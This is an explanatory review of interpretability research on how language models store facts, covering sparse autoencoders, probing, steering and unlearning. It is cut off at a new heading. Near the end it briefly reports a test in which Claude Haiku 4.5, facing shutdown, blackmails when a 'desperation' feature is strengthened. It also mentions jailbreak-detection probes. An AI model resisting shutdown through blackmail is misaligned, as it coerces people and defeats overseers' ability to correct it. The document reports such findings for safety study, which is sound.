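# Auditing what a language model has stored: what feature-level interpretability can show, and why it rarely traces a single fact to its source

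## What does it mean to say that a language model has stored a fact?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the end and starts again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models with extra training in conversation. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text rather than entering facts by hand, and afterwards it can supply much of what that text contained, from capital cities to the directors of films.

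Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, would like to audit a model to determine whether it holds a particular piece of information and how the information got there. That requires some agreement on what "holds" means, and there is little. Researchers have used the word "knowledge" rather loosely for language models, according to *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which compares the definitions that philosophers and computer scientists prefer.

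### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model works on *tokens*, short chunks of text from a fixed list. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, whose lists each contain about 50,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, but a rare name is split into several, so "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

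For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and revises it through a stack of layers. The layers do this using *weights*, which are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every user and every prompt. The numbers the model computes while processing a particular text are its *activations*. These change with the prompt and vanish when the model has finished. So anything about a film that persists in the model from one conversation to the next must be in the weights.

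Layers come in two kinds, which alternate. An *attention* layer moves information between tokens. It takes something from the vector of an earlier token and adds it to the vector of a later one, never the other way round. An *MLP* layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Neither kind overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it on. If we count one attention layer and one MLP layer as a pair, the vector for token $i$ after pair $\ell$ is

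$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention update and $m$ is the MLP update. This running sum is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. All communication between layers goes through it, and whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token on its list.

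### How a model recalls the director of a film

The correct continuation of the prompt "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" is Sidney Lumet, who made the film in 1957. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (12 Angry Men, directed by, Sidney Lumet). The prompt contains only the subject and the relation. If the model can supply the object from its weights, the fact is *stored knowledge*, which most papers call "parametric knowledge". If the prompt had opened with a paragraph on Lumet's career, the model could have taken the name from there, and the fact would have been *prompt-supplied knowledge*, or "contextual knowledge".

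Geva and colleagues' 2023 account of how a model gets from subject to object has two main steps. In the early layers, the model gathers attributes of the subject at the subject's last token, here "Men", which is the earliest point at which the whole title is available. Since information only moves forward, the vector at "Men" cannot depend on the words "was directed by". The early layers therefore add whatever the weights associate with the film (a drama, a jury, Lumet, perhaps an actor or two), regardless of which attribute the sentence will need. In later layers, attention at the final token, "by", selects the attribute that fits the relation and moves it to that token. Geva and colleagues count three steps because they treat the arrival of the relation's information at the final token as a separate step.

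The evidence comes from experiments that switched off parts of the models, using roughly 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Another experiment converted the vector at the subject's last token into its 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. In the upper layers, close to half of such tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the early MLP updates cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%. The step that picks out the answer also matters, because the correct object ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's token, and the attention update moved it to first place.

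This last pattern appeared in around 70% of the prompts, so the other answers came about in some other way. Later studies have supported the outline more than the details. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2 models for films, songs, cities and basketball players. In one of their examples, the model recognises the title 12 Angry Men but not the invented "20 Angry Men". But when Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models, early MLP layers mattered most only in the GPT and Llama families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more. Where a fact enters the residual stream therefore seems to depend on the model family.

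*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives a deliberately simplified example of how weights could store a fact. Suppose one direction in the residual stream stands for Michael Jordan and another for playing basketball. A single weight linking them could encode the fact, because any activity along the Jordan direction would produce activity along the basketball direction. Real models spread such links over many neurons, but the same principle applies. The weights hold the fact all the time, as a disposition, while the activations hold it only when the model is processing text that triggers it.

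### Three things "stored" can mean

People can't observe a disposition directly, so they infer it from its effects, and they look for those effects in different places. Someone who says that a model has stored a fact may mean that the model answers correctly, that its activations carry the answer whatever the model outputs, or that its weights would yield the answer with further effort to extract it.

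The oldest and easiest way to test whether a model has stored a fact is to check whether it answers correctly. Early studies credited a model with a fact if it filled the gap in a sentence like "The capital of Germany is". But a model can complete one such sentence and fail on another with the same meaning. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how much the result depends on how the question is asked, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can usually supply the object when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the object appears. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers four questions correctly, two that ask for the object and two that ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34%.

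So a model might complete the 12 Angry Men prompt correctly but fail to name the jury drama that Lumet directed. An auditor who tried only the reversed question would wrongly record the fact as missing. The opposite error is also possible. A model with nothing stored about this film could still answer Lumet, since he is a reasonable guess for an American drama of the 1950s.

A model's activations can carry more information about which answers are correct than its output does. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked three mid-sized open models about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They trained a simple classifier on other questions to estimate from the model's activations whether a candidate answer was correct. They then compared the classifier with methods based on the model's output probabilities, scoring each by how often it ranked the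 correct answer higher in pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The classifier scored on average 40% higher than the best of the other methods, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. In 1,000 tries, it produced "Volvo" but never the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses". Output probability ranked 3 of the 8 pairs correctly, while the classifier ranked all 8 correctly. Across the whole set, 9% of questions had a true answer that the model never produced but the classifier ranked above every wrong candidate.

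This is strong evidence that a model stores more than its output shows, but the classifier can assess only candidates that the researchers supply. For 12 Angry Men, it could show that the activations favour Lumet over other directors only if the auditor had put his name on the list.

Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on how much effort goes into eliciting it. One mild form of effort is letting the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which the literature calls "thinking". Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that this helps even with questions that take a single step, letting models give correct answers that are otherwise practically out of reach. Calderon and colleagues found that models built for thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts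 that they did not encode.

Further training is a more intensive way to recover a stored fact, and it matters most after *unlearning*, which is training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. Accuracy on other removed facts, which nobody could guess from the retraining material, returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

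Suppose a developer has tried to remove our film from a model. The model now continues the prompt with some other name, and a classifier finds nothing in the activations that favours Lumet. By both tests, the fact appears to be gone. But after brief training on other films and their directors, the model names Lumet again. That training data did not mention him, so the weights almost certainly held the association all along.

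The argument only works if the effort to recover a fact does not supply it. Training a model long enough on the sentence "Sidney Lumet directed 12 Angry Men" will make it answer "Sidney Lumet" whether or not it had stored the fact before. Researchers therefore restrict the retraining material. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), for instance, uses paragraphs on the erased topic that leave out direct answers to the test questions, and counts any recovery as a sign that the erasure suppressed the information without removing it. A failure to recover the information is weaker evidence that it is gone, since some other effort might have succeeded.

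### Three questions for an auditor

The simplest question about the Lumet fact is *presence*, or whether the model holds it. That depends on whether the auditor means the model's answers, activations or weights, and a report that doesn't specify which is hard to interpret. One tool for such audits, the feature dictionary, rewrites activations as a short list of labelled features. It gives direct evidence of what the activations carry, but only indirect evidence of what the weights hold.

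*Use* concerns whether a particular answer came from the model's weights or from the prompt. If a user pastes in an encyclopedia article about 12 Angry Men and then asks who directed it, the reply "Sidney Lumet" could have come from either. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) make the two sources disagree. They record what a model answers unaided, then put a contradicting statement before the same query (in one example, that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan) and see which answer the model gives. For our film, the prompt would first name another director. A model that repeated that name would be drawing on the prompt, while one that still answered "Lumet" would be drawing on its weights. The models in the study mostly followed the prompt. This test works only when someone has staged a conflict. In ordinary use the prompt and the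 weights often agree, and then the output alone cannot show which one the answer came from.

*Origin* refers to the training documents from which the model learned that Lumet directed the film. An auditor might establish that the fact is present and that a given answer relied on it, but still be unable to name a single page it came from, because a film this famous will have appeared in a great many.

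The "context" of an answer can mean either the prompt, which the model is processing when it answers, or the source text from its training, which is no longer available to it. An audit of stored knowledge has to cover both the question of use, which concerns the prompt, and the question of origin, which concerns the source text.

People with privacy or copyright claims need to know whether a model contains their data or work, because their case may depend on it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) considers how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from a model when deciding whether the model counts as anonymous. Safety evaluators need to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, even if it does not produce that information by default. Developers who must delete data face perhaps the hardest version of the problem, since *Rethinking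 Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten answers can return after training on sentences that have the same format as the deleted ones but name different people or things.

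## How does a feature dictionary make a model's activations readable?

An auditor who inspects a model's residual stream at the last token of "12 Angry Men" finds a vector of perhaps a few thousand unlabeled numbers. A feature dictionary replaces this vector with *features*, which are directions in activation space. Each feature has a strength at the current token and usually a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers mostly build these dictionaries by training a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), on the model's activations.

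### Why not read single neurons?

Early interpretability researchers looked for concepts in *neurons*, the units inside an MLP layer that each output one number. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a model could represent many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other only a little, as long as few are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, a typical concept involves many neurons and a typical neuron takes part in many concepts, so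 it makes sense to look for directions instead of studying single neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built on this hypothesis when they trained dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers still disagree about whether most neurons have several meanings. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that short descriptions fit most neurons, while Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as having several meanings each.

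### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into an intermediate form. In an SAE, the intermediate form is the list of feature strengths. This list is longer than the input, often 16 to 64 times as long, but nearly all of its entries are zero for any one token.

Call the input $x$. It is the vector of $D$ numbers for one token at one layer. The *encoder* computes a strength for every feature $j$:

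$$f_j(x) = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here $w_j$ is a list of $D$ learned weights and $b_j$ is a learned offset. The product $w_j \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points the same way as $w_j$. The function $\sigma$ then sets weak scores to zero, and SAE designs differ in how it does so:

- *ReLU* turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- *JumpReLU* has a learned threshold for each feature and zeroes every score below it.
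- *TopK* keeps the $K$ largest scores for the token and zeroes the rest.

The *decoder* rebuilds the vector by adding up the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

The vector $d_j$, which has length 1, is the direction of feature $j$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is another learned offset. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, over millions or billions of tokens, to make this loss as small as possible:

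$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes feature strength, which pushes the SAE towards using few features, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. TopK designs can omit this penalty because $K$ already caps the number of active features.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find. They hope that a sentence involves only a few of the world's concepts, and that the best way to rebuild the model's activations from a few parts is therefore to use parts that correspond to concepts.

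Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, where 100% would mean a perfect copy. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

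*Transcoders* and *crosscoders* are closely related to this design. A transcoder predicts the output of a later part of the model instead of rebuilding its own input. A crosscoder learns a single set of features for several layers or for two models.

### What a close reconstruction can lose

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, $x = (3, 0.2)$, and that a dictionary has three features with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, 0.8). (Three directions in a two-dimensional space are superposition in miniature.) To keep things simple, let the encoder use the same directions with no offsets, and let every feature have a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5. The scores are

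$$A: 3 \qquad B: 0.2 \qquad C: 3 \times (-0.6) + 0.2 \times 0.8 = -1.64$$

Only A clears the threshold, so the reconstruction is (3, 0). It keeps 99.6% of the squared length of $x$ (9 out of 9.04) but loses the second component entirely.

A sparsity penalty can have the same effect without a threshold. If B has strength $f$, its part of the loss is $(0.2 - f)^2 + \lambda f$. When $\lambda$ is at least 0.4, this is smallest at $f = 0$, so the best solution for the SAE is to leave the small component out.

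Suppose the large component stands for "well-known American film" and the small one carries the fact that Lumet directed it. The model's later layers take the original vector as input, including the 0.2. A weight of 20 would turn that 0.2 into 4, so the model could answer "Lumet" quite confidently. But the auditor's readout would list only feature A, and the auditor might conclude that the model recognises the film but has stored nothing about its director. The missing part is the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, here (0, 0.2), which has no features or labels.

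There is some evidence that real SAEs behave the same way. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) observed that dictionaries for GPT-2 Small tended to learn features with larger magnitudes, and they reproduced this tendency in toy models.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were the most common ones. When all directions were equally common, which is less like real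 text, TopK recovered 99.9%. The experiment shows that explained variance is a poor guide to how many features an SAE misses, though artificial data can't establish how many SAEs miss in a language model.

### From strengths to labels

After training, a feature is only a number in a list. To find out what it stands for, researchers run a lot of text through the model and collect the passages in which the feature is strongest. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages. For one feature in their largest dictionary, the examples shown all mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

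A dictionary can have thousands or millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so they use a language model. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The language model receives passages in which the feature is strong and passages in which it is weak, and names the concept that the strong ones share. To score the label, a language model marks which passages in another set contain that concept, and the researchers compare its marks with the actual feature strengths. Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored a dictionary of about 32,000 features in a similar way in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

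To produce a per-token readout, the auditor runs a prompt through the model, feeds the activation at each token to the encoder, and prints the nonzero features with their labels, strongest first. For the last token of our film title, an imaginary readout might begin with "courtroom dramas", "black-and-white cinema" and "the word *men* in titles".

A feature's label is more reliable for strong activations than for weak ones. Templeton and colleagues had another model rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features matched the feature's label. Strong activations matched well, while weak ones occurred on related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks for the bridge feature. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature activates when its concept appears. They also had a model describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict their activity from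 the descriptions, and the features were significantly more interpretable. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the dictionary was not simply relabeling neurons.

### Steering

A label derived from texts describes when a feature is active, but it doesn't establish that the feature affects the answer. *Steering* tests for an effect by changing the feature's strength while the model runs. The researcher raises or lowers one entry in the list of strengths, runs the decoder, and replaces the model's original activation with the result (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*). In the two-number example, setting B to 2 would pass (3, 2) to the later layers.

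When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also found a feature that was active on many kinds of programming error. Raising it on correct code made the model invent an error message, and pushing it far below zero on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. These results are striking because the researchers had labelled the features only from texts in which they were active. But the model never reached such a high value for the bridge feature by itself on the sampled text, so the experiment shows how the feature can change the model's output but gives little evidence of its effect on ordinary answers.

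Lowering a feature that is already active comes closer to that. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass. Two transcoder features were active on the word "green", with similar top texts and similar effects on the output vocabulary. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature fed later features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

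They then collected ten groups of three to five such lookalikes and had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which feature in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 from top texts alone and 0.381 when it also saw which later features each candidate was connected to. The test was hard because they had chosen features that looked alike. Still, an auditor needs more than the label to know whether a feature labelled "Sidney Lumet" contributed to an answer.

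### Different dictionaries for the same model

A larger dictionary can replace a broad feature with several more specific ones, which is called *feature splitting*. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. The number of concepts a model appears to have therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size, which the researcher chooses. Splitting can also make a general feature miss cases it should cover. Paulo and Belrose describe how a feature such as "starts with the letter L" can fail to become active on "lion" because a feature for that particular word is active instead.

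Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ. An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

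Two 131,000-feature dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared 30% of their features. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, two 32,000-feature dictionaries shared 42%. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia dictionary had no counterpart in any of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. TopK dictionaries, which recovered the most true directions in the artificial data, depended more on the seed than ReLU dictionaries did.

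Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One was labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865, and its nearest partner in the other dictionary was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

The two-number example illustrates how this can happen. The vector (3, 0.2) equals 3 parts of A plus 0.2 of B, but it also equals 3.15 parts of A plus 0.25 of C. Both sums are exact, and each uses two features. With many more directions than dimensions, such alternatives are common, and the starting values can affect which one training reaches.

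Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make a similar point with far more data. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing stable features damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable ones were active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space from one run to the next, but each run divided that region into features differently.

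This makes seed dependence look less damaging than the 30% figure suggests, at least for broad and common concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs and keeping the ones most likely to reappear, and it explained nearly as much variance as before. An auditor interested in a film that few people mention should be more careful, because Paulo and Belrose found that the features active least often tended to be unique to one run.

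### Simpler methods did better at known tasks

If SAEs separate a model's concepts, they should make each one easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) using *probes*, simple classifiers like those Gekhman and colleagues trained to recognise correct answers. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Some probes used the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, while others used the original activations. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

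To keep the comparison fair, they tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five standard methods, then picking the method that did best on validation data for each task, improved results. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no average gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare, where they should have had more of an advantage. SAE probes did not beat ordinary logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team admits it wanted SAEs to win and describes a pattern of promising results disappearing once it found a strong baseline.

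Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on data that included new datasets and new kinds of jailbreak (text meant to get round a model's safeguards). Probes on the original activations were nearly perfect. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes on about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks and datasets. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

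Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions, and on the new data it did significantly worse than the same kind of probe trained on the original activations. This is the (3, 0.2) problem in a real model, because the original vector contained information that was partly lost in the reconstruction. They could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn a concept of harmful intent or the model had no such single concept. The team decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority.

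Steering has had the same problem. Peng and colleagues summarise a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which simply asking the model to bring up a concept worked better than steering with the matching feature.

The negative probing results rest on one of the field's better tests, which makes them harder to blame on the test itself. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, and found that its most reliable measure was the one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. Chanin advises researchers to drop two other measures because, at some settings, both gave an SAE lower scores the longer it had trained.

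Good scores can mislead as well. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for how well labels fitted, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's answers. The mildest version still allowed a fair amount of learning, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a learned part of up to 0.6. Even so, the small gap makes it hard to treat a high score as proof that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Heap and colleagues, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, obtained plausible labels even from SAEs trained on language models with random weights. Such models have learned nothing, so a labelled feature may reflect the input text rather than anything the model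 has stored.

### Looking for what nobody thought to ask

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think people have drawn the wrong lesson from them. Detecting basketball players or making a model talk about a bridge starts with a concept the researcher has already named, and many other tools can do these tasks. But a probe can't list concepts that nobody has specified. In the successful uses of SAEs they describe, researchers discover the concept, for example by searching the features of news headlines for those that predict how many readers click.

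DeepMind's own experience partly supports this. Using SAE features, Smith and colleagues found that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets, which a probe could have exploited. They thought they might have found the problem without SAEs, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues did find faults in the datasets they used with simpler methods. So SAEs may help more by making such problems quicker and easier to find than by revealing problems that other methods would miss.

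Some 2026 work fits the defenders' view. Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe an audit that found several features related to desperation. They tested these in a scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has material for blackmail. Strengthening one feature led the model to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. The dictionary gave the researchers candidate features, but they needed steering to find which one affected the behavior. In the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson call SAEs a valuable tool and present a new variant.

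DeepMind and Anthropic now both give less priority to the larger goal of breaking a whole model down into readable parts. DeepMind's team announced its move towards more practical goals in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a substantial shift at Anthropic from full decomposition towards present-day safety work. Anthropic is also trying to do without lists of features, on the grounds that the output of tools like SAEs still takes work to interpret. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns activations directly into text.

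By Peng and colleagues' distinction, a dictionary is a poor tool for checking whether a model's activations encode Lumet's name, because the auditor already has the name and could train a probe on other films and their directors. A dictionary is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to ask. Its faults also matter less then, because the auditor can check a surprising finding by steering, with a probe or by questioning the model, and a dictionary trained with a different seed may include what the first one missed.

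## Do feature activations show what a model knows about a person, film or place?

Some features respond to whether a name is familiar to the model. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found one feature that is active at the end of "12 Angry Men" and another that is active at the end of the invented title "20 Angry Men". They suggest that models may represent something about the limits of their own knowledge. If such features tracked stored knowledge, an auditor could run a list of names through a model and learn which people, films and places it knows about without questioning it. Later studies have mostly confirmed that features like these separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but have found much less support for the idea that the model relies on them.

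### How the search worked

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 entities (basketball players, films, cities and songs) from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each had a few attributes, which for a film were its director, screenwriter, release date, genre, running time and cast. They had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (the versions without chat training) complete a sentence about each attribute. An entity counted as *known* if the model got at least two attributes right and as *unknown* if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They accept that this rule misclassifies some entities, because a model can guess a genre or have stored facts about a film that the prompts didn't test.

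They then ran the names through the model and looked at the residual stream at the last token of each name, using a public set of dictionaries that covers every layer. Each feature $j$ got a separation score:

$$s_j = (\text{share of known entities where } j \text{ is active}) - (\text{share of unknown entities where } j \text{ is active})$$

They computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by its lowest score of the four. A feature active on 80% of known films and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7 for films, but if it scored 0.05 for songs, it would be ranked by the 0.05. This picks out features that work for all four types of entity. They also dropped any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens. To find features for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction.

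The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", and the top known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often. This check is useful because it does not depend on the rule about two correct attributes.

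Next they steered the chat version of the model, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example the model invented an answer about a nonexistent basketball player. When they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, the model declined far less often. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

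They also found a plausible mechanism for these effects. Some attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) move the right attribute to the final token, and these heads attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the entity's name, even for known entities.

### A familiar name can come with missing facts

This search doesn't tie any feature to a particular fact. The two features respond in the same way to a film, a city and a basketball player, so they can't encode a director's name. The labelling rule is also loose, because it counts 12 Angry Men as known if the model gets the genre and release date right, whether or not the weights link the film to its director, Sidney Lumet.

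A more basic limit is that information only moves forward through the text, so the known-entity feature has exactly the same strength at "Men" whether the rest of the sentence is about the director or the running time. At most, the feature could reflect how much the model has stored about the film overall.

In a larger model, familiarity can even lead to wrong answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace how features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another on the way to an answer. The paper describes a default tendency to respond that the model can't answer, which "known entity" features switch off for a name like Michael Jordan. But a name can be familiar enough to switch off this default even when the model lacks the fact in question, and the model can then make up an answer.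 The paper's example is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

An auditor who took the known-entity feature as proof of knowledge would get such cases wrong. The evidence from Haiku is also limited more generally, because Lindsey and colleagues traced a simplified copy of the model and got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as examples of mechanisms that exist and make no claim about how common those mechanisms are.

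Ferrando and colleagues looked for something closer to knowledge of a particular answer. Using questions that an older chat model, Gemma 2B, had answered, they searched for features whose activation strength just before the answer differed between correct and incorrect replies. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature can be used as a rough warning of error, but it doesn't show what the model has stored.

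### Four claims about one feature

Even a familiarity signal would be useful if the model acted on it, because an auditor could then use the feature to predict when the model will answer and when it will decline. The steering results seem to support this. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, argue that they don't, or at least that steering can't settle it. They separate four claims that people tend to run together:

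- *Association*: the feature separates two kinds of input, such as known and unknown entities.
- *Control*: changing the feature changes the model's behavior.
- *Sufficiency*: giving the feature a value that it takes on ordinary text is enough to reproduce the behavior.
- *Use*: the model's own computation depends on the feature.

One audit tested Ferrando and colleagues' two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On 800 held-out entities, both features were still associated with whether the model knew the entity, with an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature. These scores are decent for single features, though the unknown-entity feature still puts about a quarter of random pairs of one known and one unknown entity in the wrong order.

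The published steering also worked in Che and Li's tests. On 400 questions about unknown entities, it raised the share on which the model abstained (gave no real answer, for instance by saying it did not know) from 33% to 79%. Ferrando and colleagues had reported nearly 100%. Part of the difference comes from scoring. Ferrando and colleagues searched the replies for stock phrases, and by that rule the steered model would have abstained 92% of the time. Che and Li had a language model judge each reply, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators.

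The trouble starts with the size of the push. The steering adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream itself. In Che and Li's measurements, this moved the unknown-entity feature from a median of 4.8 to about 118, while the highest value they saw without any editing was 31.7. They therefore asked what happens at values the feature can actually reach. On 400 new questions, they set it to 15.5 at the last token of the name, which is near the 95th percentile of its ordinary values. Abstention went from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change of 1.5 points that could easily be chance. Setting it to 118 at the same token raised abstention to 49%. (The published steering also edits the tokens after the name, which is probably why its effect was larger still.)

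### Exchanging values between matched prompts

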